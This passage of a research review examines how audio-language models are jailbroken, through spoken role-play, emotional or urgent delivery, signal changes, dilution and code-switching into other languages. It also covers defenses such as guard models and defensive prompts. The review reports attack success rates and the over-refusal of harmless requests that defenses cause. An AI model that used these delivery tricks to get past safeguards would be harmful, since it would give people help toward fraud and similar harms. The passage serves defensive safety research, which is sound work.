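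On Qwen3-Omni and both Voxtral models, one role-play attempt succeeded more often than 20 attempts with different deliveries. The delivery attacks had the advantage of more tries, so role-play was the stronger attack per attempt on these models.

Audio Flamingo 3 shows the reverse pattern. Signal changes raised its attack success rate from 22 to 62 percent, while role-play lowered it to 5 percent, the literal version to 7 percent, and the diluted version to 5 percent. The decreases may be because the model follows long spoken instructions poorly, but the experiment doesn't test this. Developers of Audio Flamingo 3 would have good reason to care about robustness to signal changes.

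Ten models are too few to tell whether resistance to signal changes is related to resistance to role-play. The correlation between the two attack success rates is 0.15 across all ten models, but it rises to 0.65 without Audio Flamingo 3.

The two Voxtral models also account for about two-thirds of the successful literal jailbreaks. Among the other eight models, literal jailbreaks succeeded 7.0 percent of the time, barely more than plain speech at 5.8 percent. Role-play still succeeded 26.9 percent of the time, so its advantage doesn't depend on the two unusually permissive Voxtral models.

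### Why a fictional frame can change the answer

A request for help with bank fraud is still audible when it is part of a story. Researchers usually explain the change in the model's answer by competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions, including instructions to play a part, and to refuse harmful requests. A fictional frame adds instructions to follow without removing the reason to refuse, and the model may follow them instead of refusing. Feng and colleagues interpret their role-play result this way.

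A second explanation is that safety training has gaps. If the training examples are mostly direct requests, a model may learn to refuse those without learning to refuse the same request inside a story. Both explanations are plausible and compatible, but Feng and colleagues measured only the models' answers and didn't examine their training data or internal vectors, so the experiment doesn't support one explanation over the other.

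More direct evidence comes from text models. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested four open models with four role-play frames, pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. Without role-play, the models refused between 41.0 and 99.4 percent of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. With role-play, the average refusal rate fell to between 0 and 10.4 percent.

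The researchers then measured whether the models still represented the harmful requests differently from the harmless ones. Let $r$ now stand for the average difference between the two groups' internal vectors without role-play, and $\delta$ for the same difference with role-play. Their score is

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and a score near 0 means it has almost vanished along that direction. They computed the score twice, once over the words of the request and once over the tokens that introduce the model's answer.

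For requests that the model refused when asked plainly but not in role-play, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 over the request and only 0.09 to 0.14 where the answer begins. When the model still refused in role-play, the score where the answer begins was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. These ranges cover three of the models and one of the two request sets. The models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests while processing them, but much less of that distinction remained when they started to answer.

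For most of the models, the plain prompts included a short standard system message that the role-play prompts lacked, so role-play wasn't the only thing that changed. Gemma, which doesn't accept system messages, had none in either condition and gave nearly the same scores, 0.80 and 0.11. The system message is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, at least in Gemma.

To test whether the weaker signal causes the loss of refusal or only accompanies it, Chowdhury and colleagues also edited the internal vectors where the answer begins. Adding back the difference that role-play had removed raised refusal to 100 percent in some settings. That figure is probably too high because they chose those settings using the same requests, but later edits also restored many refusals on requests they had set aside.

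The edits made the models refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. On Llama, reversing the average effect of the fictional scenario raised refusals by 59 percentage points for harmful requests and 34 for their harmless counterparts. On Gemma, the increases were 75 and 87 points, respectively. These experiments give good evidence that the internal state just before the answer influences refusal under role-play, but they don't show that role-play works by switching off a mechanism specific to harm.

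*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that some jailbreaks of text models suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remains. In some cases persuasion also reversed the harmfulness signal, so the model represented a harmful request as harmless. A defense that looks for an internal sign of harm might catch role-play but miss some persuasion. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and hypothesizes that certain jailbreaks exploit this gap.

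None of these studies used audio. Foo and Lee also found their refusal direction in audio-language models at the position just before the answer, so a similar mechanism is plausible in spoken role-play. But the text results don't predict how a particular audio model will behave. Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio use language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, whose text versions lost nearly all their refusals in Chowdhury and colleagues' tests. Spoken role-play succeeded on only 5 percent of requests to Audio Flamingo 3 and 12 percent to DeSTA2.5-Audio. It's unclear how much of this difference comes from speech, because the role-play frames and scoring also differed. The text study measured missing refusals, which weren't necessarily unsafe answers.

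### What a guard and a defensive prompt stopped

Feng and colleagues tested two defenses. The first is a guard model, a separate classifier that checks the recording and can block it before it reaches the audio-language model. The second is a defensive prompt, a written instruction for the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally, including those on sensitive subjects.

| Attack or measure | No defense (%) | Guard model (%) | Defensive prompt (%) |
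|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Literal jailbreak | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Role-play | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Harmful request among harmless ones | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Best of 20 changes of delivery | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Best of 20 signal changes | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Benign refusal rate | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

Feng and colleagues report that, averaged across these results, the guard reduced attack success by 33 percent and the prompt reduced it by 74 percent. Those averages mix single attempts with best-of-20 results and include plain speech, so the separate rows are more informative.

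The guard stopped nearly all the otherwise successful literal jailbreaks and more than half of the otherwise successful role-play attacks, but had little effect on attacks that used dilution or changes of delivery. Its design and training suggest why. In *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier that takes the output of a frozen Whisper encoder as input. They trained and tested it on 6,310 English studio recordings, about 2,000 of them malicious. Most of the malicious ones were attempts to override a system's instructions, deceive it or extract credentials. A literal jailbreak sounds much like these examples, but a plain question about a harmful subject may not. This would explain why the guard stopped 98 percent of otherwise successful literal jailbreaks but only 38 percent of otherwise successful plain requests.

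Dilution may exploit another feature of the design. The guard averages the encoder's vectors over the whole recording before classifying it:

$$h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the encoder's output at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. Ranjan and colleagues chose the average because it emphasizes content that lasts throughout an utterance and downplays brief events. When the fraud request is one short item in a list of harmless tasks, most of the speech being averaged is harmless. This is an inference from the design, and neither team tested it.

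The guard probably failed on changes of delivery for at least two reasons that have little to do with emotion or accent. Ranjan and colleagues warn that the classifier won't work reliably outside English, and most of these recordings were in other languages. The guard also had to block every successful recording among the 20, because the attack counted if even one got through. A guard trained on many languages might do considerably better.

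The guard's results on its own test set did little to predict these problems. On 947 recordings much like its training data, it was 99.16 percent accurate and wrongly flagged only one of 647 safe recordings. But in Feng and colleagues' experiment, it raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by nearly 14 percentage points. Those requests can touch on drugs, violence or fraud, and are harder to classify than requests to set a timer or tell a joke.

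The defensive prompt was more effective against everything except literal jailbreaks. It lowered role-play's success rate to 9.7 percent, but the models then refused 46.1 percent of harmless requests. As with Roh and colleagues' system prompt, plain harmful requests almost never succeeded, but role-play still succeeded about 30 times as often.

The prompt reduces usefulness much more on some models than on others. On MiDashengLM, role-play's success rate fell from 52 to 15 percent, while benign refusals rose only from 5 to 14 percent. On Voxtral-Small, role-play fell from 86 to 18 percent, but benign refusals rose from 1 to 51 percent. The prompt also raised the success rate of dilution on Voxtral-Small from 39 to 50 percent. A developer can't assume that an instruction tuned on one model will give the same tradeoff between blocking attacks and answering benign requests on another.

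Feng and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests only when the requests were spoken plainly. They didn't test harmless role-play, such as a bank employee rehearsing how to respond to a suspicious caller. A defense that refused every fictional scene would therefore stop all role-play attacks without scoring worse on their measure. Chowdhury and colleagues' edits made Gemma refuse harmless requests inside the same frames, which suggests that this is a practical risk. Testing whether a defense responds to the harm or to the fiction would require putting harmless requests in the same kind of scene and counting how many the system refuses.

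## Emotion and urgency in the voice

A caller can use the same words to ask for help with bank fraud calmly, angrily or in a panic. Feng and colleagues' best-of-20 test of delivery can't show how much emotion matters, because most of its recordings also changed the language. An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers kept the words, language and speaker fixed.

### The same request in six emotions

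Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, used a text-to-speech program to voice 520 harmful written requests. The program read each request neutrally and in five emotions, each at low, medium and high intensity, copying the tone from a public collection of acted speech. This produced 8,320 recordings. At least three people checked that each recording sounded natural and matched the text, then labeled its emotion and intensity. If they disagreed, the researchers made a new recording and repeated the check until the labels were unanimous.

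The researchers played the recordings to eight open models and two of Google's Gemini models. GPT-4o judged whether each answer followed the request and gave harmful information. The unsafe rate in the table is the share of recordings that got such an answer, with the three intensities combined.

| Model | Neutral (%) | Angry (%) | Disgusted (%) | Fearful (%) | Happy (%) | Sad (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
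| Qwen2-Audio | 1.54 | 1.15 | 2.11 | 1.47 | 1.99 | 2.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 3.27 | 8.01 | 5.58 | 4.62 | 4.68 | 3.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.73 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 2.63 | 3.14 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.08 | 2.76 | 4.81 | 2.89 | 3.98 | 2.82 |
| SpeechGPT | 17.50 | 12.82 | 14.87 | 14.36 | 14.48 | 16.35 |
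| SALMONN 7B | 34.23 | 22.31 | 28.08 | 21.73 | 32.18 | 30.19 |
| SALMONN 13B | 72.88 | 70.77 | 81.03 | 72.88 | 71.15 | 72.56 |
| Typhoon-audio | 64.04 | 71.79 | 67.76 | 67.50 | 68.85 | 69.29 |

The models differed in which emotion made them least safe, and SpeechGPT and SALMONN 7B were least safe with a neutral voice. Emotion seemed to matter a little for the six models that usually refuse (the first six in the table). Their unsafe rate averaged 1.7 percent for neutral speech and 2.4 percent for emotional speech. The other four models averaged 47 percent for neutral speech and 46 percent for emotional speech.

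Many of these differences are too small to interpret. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate of unsafe answers doubled from neutral to sad speech, but the counts were one in 520 neutral recordings and six in 1,560 sad ones. Feng and colleagues report no significance tests.

### Whether moderate emotion is worst

The researchers expected stronger emotion to be more dangerous. For each model, they tested this by comparing the three intensities of the non-neutral emotion with the highest unsafe rate.

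| Model and emotion | Low (%) | Medium (%) | High (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, sad | 2.31 | 3.46 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, sad | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio, fearful | 1.15 | 1.35 | 0.58 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6, angry | 3.46 | 3.65 | 16.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, disgusted | 2.69 | 3.27 | 3.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, disgusted | 3.27 | 6.15 | 5.00 |
| SpeechGPT, sad | 15.58 | 17.69 | 15.77 |
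| SALMONN 7B, happy | 34.62 | 29.04 | 32.88 |
| SALMONN 13B, disgusted | 88.08 | 72.31 | 82.69 |
| Typhoon-audio, angry | 70.96 | 74.23 | 70.19 |

Medium intensity was the least safe level for only five of the ten models, although Feng and colleagues conclude that this was true of most. In those five, it was worse than the next-worst level by 1 to 17 requests out of 520. Even if intensity had no effect, there would be about a one-in-seven chance of medium being worst in at least five of the nine models that had no tie.

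The two largest effects don't fit the pattern either. SALMONN 13B was safest at medium intensity. MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 88 of the 520 requests in a very angry voice, compared with 19 at medium intensity and 17 in a neutral voice. That difference is far too large to be chance, and it is the study's clearest evidence that emotion alone can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

A model may also understand emotional speech less well. The human checks make it likely that people could follow the recordings, but the researchers don't report speech recognition errors for each emotion. When the voice changed from neutral to angry, SALMONN 7B's share of answers without a refusal phrase rose from 83 to 91 percent, but its unsafe rate fell from 34 to 22 percent, as one would expect if it misheard some of the requests. Pace also varied, with disgusted recordings averaging 8.4 seconds and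 fearful ones 7.0, so comparing the emotions doesn't separate the effect of emotion from that of speed.

### Urgent words, an urgent voice and a persuasive style

The words "I need this right now" convey urgency in any voice, but urgency that comes only from a fast or panicked voice doesn't appear in the transcript. A speaking style can also be persuasive without sounding urgent, for example by sounding warm or authoritative.

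The emotion study measured none of these directly. Of the six emotions it tested, fear is the closest to urgency, and it had the lowest average unsafe rate across the ten models.

Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, tested urgency more directly. They gave Qwen2-Audio 95 harmful requests, each delivered in six ways with the same words. The model gave unsafe answers to 4 requests when the delivery was calm, 38 when it was panicked, 35 when it was angry and 32 when it was fast. They had equalized the loudness and excluded requests whose recordings didn't match the transcript.

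They also compared emotional wording with emotional delivery. The emotional wording included urgency, anger and appeals to authority, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of urgency.

| Wording | Unsafe answers, calm voice (of 95) | Unsafe answers, emotional voice (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 44 |
| Emotional | 11 | 48 |

The voice appears to matter much more than the wording, but the table probably exaggerates the difference. The figure of 44 matches the number of requests that succeeded in at least one of the six deliveries, so it seems to reflect six attempts per request for the emotional voice. Comparing the 38 for the panicked version alone with the 11 for emotional wording is fairer, and the gap is still large.

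Whispering succeeded on 28 requests and a commanding voice, from a different speaker, on 29, though these deliveries have little in common with panic. The five altered deliveries produced 162 successes among at most 44 requests, so each vulnerable request succeeded with nearly four of the five on average. This looks more like a general weakness to unusual speech on certain requests than a response to urgency. Qian and Li suggest that safety training may have included too little emotionally intense speech, though they don't rule out other explanations.

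These results are hard to reconcile with those of the emotion study. An angry voice got unsafe answers from Qwen2-Audio 37 percent of the time in Qian and Li's experiment, but only 1.15 percent of the time in the emotion study, slightly less than a neutral voice did. Differences in intensity can't explain the gap. Even if every unsafe answer in the emotion study had come from the angriest recordings, the rate for those would have been only 3.5 percent. The studies used different requests, speech programs and judges, any of which might matter. Qian and Li have not released their recordings, which makes the larger effect harder to check.

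Synthetic speech doesn't seem to fully explain that larger effect. When three people read 20 of the requests in a panicked voice, 25 of the 60 recordings got an unsafe answer, which is close to the synthetic result. However, the main results don't include a calm reading by the same people for comparison. The effect was smaller on GPT-4o, where 15 of the 95 requests (about 16 percent) succeeded in at least one of six deliveries, compared with about 2 percent for one calm recording.

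Emotional wording can even make a model more cautious. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) added first-person emotional statements to written requests without changing the task. The text model Llama-3.1-8B then refused 21.4 percent of harmless requests, up from 17.2 percent, while its refusal rate for harmful requests did not change consistently.

In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that persuasive spoken delivery often raised the attack success rate, though not on every model. Part of their comparison was with written text rather than neutral speech.

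### What an emotion-blind encoder would change

The argument that a perfectly robust encoder still passes on a harmful request is harder to apply to emotion. An encoder has to preserve changes in wording, but an angry reading of the same words changes only the sound, so an encoder could in principle ignore the difference.

A defense against small perturbations wouldn't cover an angry reading of a request, because people stretch and shorten words when they are angry, which shifts the sound wave far out of alignment with a neutral reading of the same words.

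A developer could instead define the permitted changes by the words. Let $x_{w,e}$ be a recording of the words $w$ in emotion $e$, and let $g$ again be the encoder and projector together. The encoder ignores emotion if

$$g(x_{w,e}) = g(x_{w,\text{neutral}}) \quad \text{for every } w \text{ and } e$$

This avoids the main problem with enlarging the permitted set, because it never gives two different sentences the same vectors. It is also much easier to define than invariance to meaning, since speech recognition programs can already group recordings by their words. A cascade nearly meets the condition.

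Emotion is therefore a partial exception to the argument. An encoder that discarded emotion could stop an attack that depends on the voice, but the model would then respond to every request as it does to the neutral version. In Qian and Li's experiment, that would cut the success rate of the panicked voice from 40 to 4 percent. In the emotion study, it would lower MiniCPM-o-2.6's unsafe rate for angry speech from 8.0 to 3.3 percent but raise SALMONN 7B's from 22 to 34 percent. Across all ten models, the average unsafe rate for emotional speech would stay at about 20 percent.

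No published experiment appears to have trained an audio-language model to ignore emotion and then measured how often jailbreaks succeed. The closest evidence is a small test of defenses by Qian and Li, which complicates the claim that perturbation-based defenses don't affect audible attacks. The added-noise defense from *SpeechGuard* lowered the success rate of their six deliveries from 46.3 to 14.7 percent, and another noise-based method lowered it to 9.5 percent. The noise may have masked the vocal cues that weakened refusal, or it may have made the requests harder to understand. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the results with defenses come from separate runs reported without exact counts.

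The paper's defense combines checks on the text, the voice and the model's response, and it lowered the rate to 3.2 percent. Removing the text check weakened the defense most, even though the attack had changed only the voice. One of the judges was also part of a simpler version of the defense, so these figures are not fully independent.

### What a voice assistant needs to hear

An assistant that can't detect emotion in a voice may give an unsafe answer to a harmless question. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang and colleagues had angry speakers ask how to use dangerous tools, such as a freshly sharpened knife. Each question was harmless as text, but a good answer would acknowledge the anger and try to calm the speaker first. Only 20 percent of responses from the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, acknowledged the anger and either warned the speaker or refused. When the researchers stated the anger in writing,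 the best text model did so 88.8 percent of the time.

Part of the problem is recognizing the emotion, which the best model did 64.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.2 percent for people. But better emotion recognition alone wouldn't be enough, since Gemini-3-Pro responded appropriately only 32 percent of the time even when the researchers told it in words that the speaker was agitated, up from 16.3 percent. Synthetic speech doesn't appear to explain the failures, since the average rate of appropriate responses across models was 5.5 percent with synthetic voices and 8.5 percent with human recordings of the same scripts.

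An emotion-blind encoder would remove little that current models use well, but it would prevent them from learning to use emotion better. In *ParaBridge*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make more use of the voice. They ran it with and without a written reminder to pay attention to the voice, then trained the version without the reminder to match the other's next-token probabilities. On Qwen3-Omni, the rate of appropriate responses to emotional speech rose from 0 to 55.6 percent, even though the training examples concerned children's voices and children nearby. Scores on three general benchmarks stayed within 0.4 points of the original. The model evidently received enough information about emotion to act on it, and could not have improved this way if the encoder had removed that information. The researchers did not test whether the training made harmful requests more likely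 to succeed in an angry or panicked voice.

A more selective approach would leave emotion in the encoder's output and train the model to refuse a harmful request however it is spoken. The model could still respond to distress when the request was harmless. Qian and Li recommend safety training that includes the same words spoken in different ways, but they didn't test it.

Such training would also need testing on harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measures how often audio models refuse requests that sound harmful but are not. Gemini-2.5 refused 65.8 percent of them in a neutral voice and 67.3 percent in a fearful one. Qwen3-Omni's refusal rate fell from 49.8 percent in the neutral voice to 45.5 percent in the fearful one.

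## Code-switching and low-resource languages

A model that learned to refuse mostly from English examples may not treat a request for help with bank fraud the same way in German, even though the meaning is the same. Feng and colleagues' delivery test can't isolate the effect of language because it also varied accent and emotion. Many people also mix languages within one utterance, which linguists call code-switching. Some languages, such as Yoruba and Chichewa, are low-resource, meaning that developers have little text or speech in them to train on.

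A model may understand a request in another language and still give harmful help because its safety training doesn't cover that language. More safety training can fix this. If the model instead misunderstands the request, it replies about something else, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. Improving comprehension without more safety training could make the model more dangerous.

Developers can distinguish weak safety coverage from poor comprehension by also giving the model harmless requests in the same language. If it answers those as well as it does in English but refuses fewer harmful ones, it probably lacks safety coverage. If it gives more off-topic replies to both, it probably doesn't understand the language well enough. Developers can also compare spoken requests with written ones. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025)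 found that spoken German drew unsafe answers 12.31 percent of the time, compared with 3.92 percent for written German, averaged over five models. Misunderstanding alone shouldn't produce more harmful answers, so the models' refusals in written German probably carried over only partly to speech.

### Mixed speech in five European languages

*SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine models on single-language and mixed-language speech. The speech was based on 100 harmful and 100 harmless written requests and used English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, which form ten pairs. Language models translated the requests and wrote the mixed versions, and a text-to-speech program read everything in one voice.

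A reviewer who grew up with German, English and Italian and is fluent in Spanish and French checked the grammar, the switches between languages and the clarity of the audio. The researchers remade any sample that failed. On the single-language recordings, a speech recognition program got between 2.4 and 7.2 percent of the words wrong. The researchers give no error rate for mixed-language speech, so the evidence that it was intelligible is the reviewer's judgment.

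The table shows averages over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven open models. GPT-4.1 sorted their answers into refusals, off-topic replies and unsafe answers. It counted an on-topic answer as unsafe if it was of some use toward the harmful goal, a lower bar than that of Feng and colleagues, who required concrete harmful help.

| Speech | Harmful requests refused (%) | Off-topic replies (%) | Unsafe answers (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
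|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 70.9 |
| English mixed with another language | 79.3 | 3.7 | 17.0 | 67.6 |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8 | 9.3 | 20.9 | 55.7 |

Mixing English with another language made little difference, and the confidence intervals for unsafe answers overlap those for single-language speech. Mixing two other languages reduced refusals by about 12 percentage points. Off-topic replies account for about 7 of those points and unsafe answers for about 4.5.

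The drop in refusals across the nine models is statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the change in unsafe answers is not by the same test (p of about 0.13). The unsafe-answer rate rose by 3 to 10 points in eight models but fell from 24.8 to 10.7 percent in SALMONN.

Mixing may also explain only part of the 4.5-point increase. The single-language average includes English, which was usually the safest language, but the last row of the table has no English. If English had drawn no unsafe answers, the other four languages would average 20.5 percent. So if English was no worse than average, mixing itself added between 0.4 and 4.5 points.

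Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that the extra unsafe answers come from a lack of safety coverage. The models answered fewer harmless requests in mixed speech, so their comprehension evidently dropped. That drop alone should also have reduced the number of harmful answers, but the models gave more of them.

This argument rules out complete misunderstanding but not partial misunderstanding. A model might recognize that a request concerns bank accounts but miss the word that makes it fraudulent, and its answer could still be useful enough to count as unsafe. Adding nonsense words to the recordings raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 18.4 percent to as much as 24.6 percent. The researchers think the models stopped recognizing the dangerous terms but kept enough context to comply.

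The difference between safety and comprehension is clearer in individual models. In mixed-language speech without English, Voxtral answered 68.5 percent of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 49.8 percent of the matching harmful ones, so it understood many of these requests and still didn't refuse. Its unsafe-answer rate was nearly as high for single-language speech, at 46.8 percent. SALMONN could barely transcribe speech in any of the five languages and refused 62 percent of harmless single-language requests, so its refusals are weak evidence that it recognized harm.

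The judge made errors too. Two people labeled a sample of 180 answers. Of their 120 labels for answers that the judge had called unsafe, 23 were "off-topic" instead. Agreement was lowest for mixed German and Italian, at 77 percent. If most of these errors involved mixed speech, the true increase in unsafe answers would be smaller.

*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi et al., 2026) used the same five languages with real voices instead of synthetic ones. Eight models gave unsafe answers 5.1 percent of the time in English and 10.0 percent in the other languages. This supports the finding that models are safer in English, but only about a quarter of the test items put the harmful content in speech. The rest put it in text, accompanied by silence or background noise.

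All five languages are widely spoken and have plenty of training data, so neither study can settle what happens in a low-resource language.

### Scoring only the requests a model understood

Aloufi and colleagues leave misunderstood requests out of the attack success rate, a method called comprehension-aware scoring. With $E_i$ again 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise, let $C_i$ be 1 if the model understood request $i$ and 0 otherwise. Then

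$$\text{comprehension-aware attack success rate} = \frac{\sum_i C_i E_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

Suppose a model hears the same 100 harmful requests in English and in Yoruba. These numbers are invented:

| Result | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Requests understood | 95 | 40 |
| Refusals | 76 | 24 |
| Unsafe answers | 19 | 16 |
| Off-topic replies | 5 | 60 |
| Ordinary attack success rate | 19% | 16% |
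| Comprehension-aware attack success rate | 20% | 40% |

When the model understands a request, it is twice as likely to give a harmful answer in Yoruba as in English, even though the ordinary rate makes it look slightly safer in Yoruba. If an update let it understand 80 of the Yoruba requests, and the share of understood requests that get harmful answers stayed the same, it would give 32 harmful answers and the ordinary rate would double.

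The ordinary rate measures how often people get harmful help from the current model, while the comprehension-aware rate gives a better idea of how well its safety training covers the language.

A short refusal doesn't show whether the model understood the request. Asking the model separately to repeat or summarize the recording would help determine this. The requests it understands may also be plainer, which could make them easier to refuse.

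*RedVox* uses a related label, "safe by accident", for answers that are harmless only because the model misunderstood. Savoldi and colleagues found that GPT-realtime-2 was the safest overall of the eight models they tested, but that 9.9 percent of its answers were safe by accident.

Leaving off-topic replies out of the *SpeechJBB* results gives a rough comprehension-aware rate of 16.7 percent for single-language speech and 23.1 percent for mixed speech without English. The increase is then 6.3 points instead of 4.5, so the ordinary rate may understate the gap in safety coverage.

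### Evidence from low-resource languages

Spoken safety tests in low-resource languages are hard to find. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models and found that only 8 percent reported safety evaluations beyond English. The best available evidence therefore comes from text.

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages could get past GPT-4's refusals. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with written requests in English and African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yoruba. The table gives averages over 16 models. The last column leaves out off-topic replies, as in the rough calculation for *SpeechJBB*.

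| Written requests | Refused (%) | Off-topic replies (%) | Unsafe answers (%) | Unsafe answers without off-topic replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.1 | 6.1 | 15.8 | 16.8 |
| Six African languages | 62.7 | 20.1 | 17.2 | 21.5 |

The ordinary attack success rate rose by only 1.4 points, going up for ten models and down for six. Excluding off-topic replies, the increase is 4.7 points. The models seem to have lacked both comprehension and safety coverage in these languages, with poor comprehension hiding much of the gap in safety coverage.

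On one set of requests in Amharic, off-topic replies fell from 50.2 percent for Grok-3 to 27.4 percent for Grok-4.3, while unsafe answers rose from 13.1 to 18.4 percent. Among on-topic replies, however, the unsafe rates were similar, at 26.3 percent for Grok-3 and 25.3 percent for Grok-4.3. The newer model apparently understood more Amharic but was about as likely as before to comply with a harmful request it understood.

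These figures depend on a judge that was often unreliable in African languages. Its labels matched the majority human label 65 percent of the time on average, but only 57 percent in Amharic. Akinode and colleagues also found that mixing English into the African-language requests reduced off-topic replies without consistently increasing unsafe answers. Better comprehension can lead to refusals as well as harmful answers.

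*LSR* (2026), a benchmark of written requests in West African languages, attributes weaker refusals to how safety training carries over between languages, not to particular prompts. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, found that poor translation limited how often written attacks succeeded.

Speech adds another chance for the model to misunderstand, so the ordinary attack success rate could be lower for spoken Yoruba than for written Yoruba even if the gap in safety coverage were the same. The divergence bound for jailbreaks read aloud can't rule this out unless the model represents written and spoken Yoruba similarly, which seems less likely when it was trained on little Yoruba speech.

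### What a better encoder can and cannot fix

Perturbation robustness doesn't help when a model already recognizes a clear request in German correctly. Whether the model refuses depends on how its language model has learned to respond to such requests in German.

An encoder could help if it gave a request the same vectors in every language, much as an encoder that ignored emotion would for every tone of voice. It would have to recognize when sentences in different languages mean the same thing, which is effectively translation. It would also have to discard the information the model uses to choose which language to answer in.

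A simpler approach is to have the model restate each request in English before answering. Ceccatelli and colleagues tested a written instruction to do this and to check the speaker's intent. Averaged over all language settings, unsafe answers fell from 18.4 to 12.5 percent, but the models also answered only 19 percent of harmless requests, down from 64 percent. GPT-4o's refusals of harmless requests rose from 11 to 89 percent, and few people would want to use an assistant that refuses this much. Because the instruction combined restating with checking intent, the test doesn't show which part caused the models to answer fewer harmless requests.

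Better speech recognition is more clearly useful for a filter that reads a transcript. If the speech recognition program drops the words that reveal a fraud request, the filter may let the request through, and an end-to-end model may still understand the recording. Voxtral's results suggest that this could happen. Its transcription accuracy scores were only 49 to 60 percent in the four non-English languages, but it identified a recording's topic about as well in those languages as in English. Some of the low transcription scores may be because Voxtral didn't follow the instruction to transcribe word for word.

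Code-switched African speech is much harder to transcribe. For *AfriSwitch*, Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026) collected 61 hours of natural speech in 16 languages and varieties from online videos and podcasts. They tested five speech recognition systems on 12 of them. The best system, Sahara V2.5, had an average word error rate of 35.9 percent, ranging from 24.6 percent for Amharic to 49.3 percent for Zulu. The other four averaged between 51 and 60 percent. Sahara appears to be a product of Intron, the researchers' company, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

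The researchers gave every system the main language of each recording, which a deployed system often wouldn't have. But they also counted missing accents and tone marks as errors, and a filter might handle some of those. Whether a filter misses a harmful request depends on which words are wrong, so a word error rate of 36 percent doesn't mean that it would miss 36 percent of harmful requests.

The errors can affect the words a filter needs. In one Swahili recording, the speaker used the same English phrase three times, and one system omitted it every time while producing a fluent Swahili transcript. Such omissions barely affect the overall error rate because most words are in the main language. If the missing phrase were the one that identified a request as fraud, the transcript could look harmless.

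A more accurate transcript would give the filter a better chance of catching harmful requests, if the filter works in the languages involved. Improving the audio-language model's speech recognition in the same way is riskier. Unless its safety training also covers those languages, some requests that now get an off-topic reply could get a harmful answer.

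## Guard models that check what was said and what is answered

A filter that reads transcripts is one kind of guard model. It works outside the audio-language model, so developers can add it without retraining anything. An input guard checks the request, and an answer guard checks the reply. Either can stop a user from getting help with bank fraud when the model would have complied.

### How AudioGuard combines voices, sounds and words

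*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) describes an input guard with two parallel paths. On one, SoundGuard scores the waveform of each recording from 0 to 1 for cues such as a child's voice, the voice of one of more than 6,000 public figures, gunfire or a scream. On the other, Whisper transcribes the speech, and a small language model called TextGuard scores the transcript for 15 kinds of harmful content, including fraud.

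Rules then combine the scores. Let $s_k$ be the score for sound cue $k$, $c_\ell$ the score for content category $\ell$, and $\tau_k$ and $\tau_\ell$ the thresholds. A rule $r$ uses a set of cues $K_r$ and a set of categories $L_r$, and it applies when

$$s_k \ge \tau_k \text{ for every } k \in K_r \quad \text{and} \quad c_\ell \ge \tau_\ell \text{ for every } \ell \in L_r$$

The rule blocks a recording only if every score reaches its threshold. A voice-cloning service might block any recording that scores at least 0.5 for a public figure's voice and at least 0.5 for fraud. If a cloned celebrity promoting a fake investment scored 0.8 and 0.7, the service would block the recording. The same voice reading a weather report might score 0.8 and 0.1, so the service would allow it.

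This rule would also miss an unknown caller who asks for help with bank fraud and scores 0.1 for the voice and 0.9 for the content. To catch that caller, the developer needs a rule that uses the fraud score alone. AudioGuard can therefore detect a semantic spoken jailbreak in an ordinary voice only as well as its transcription and TextGuard allow.

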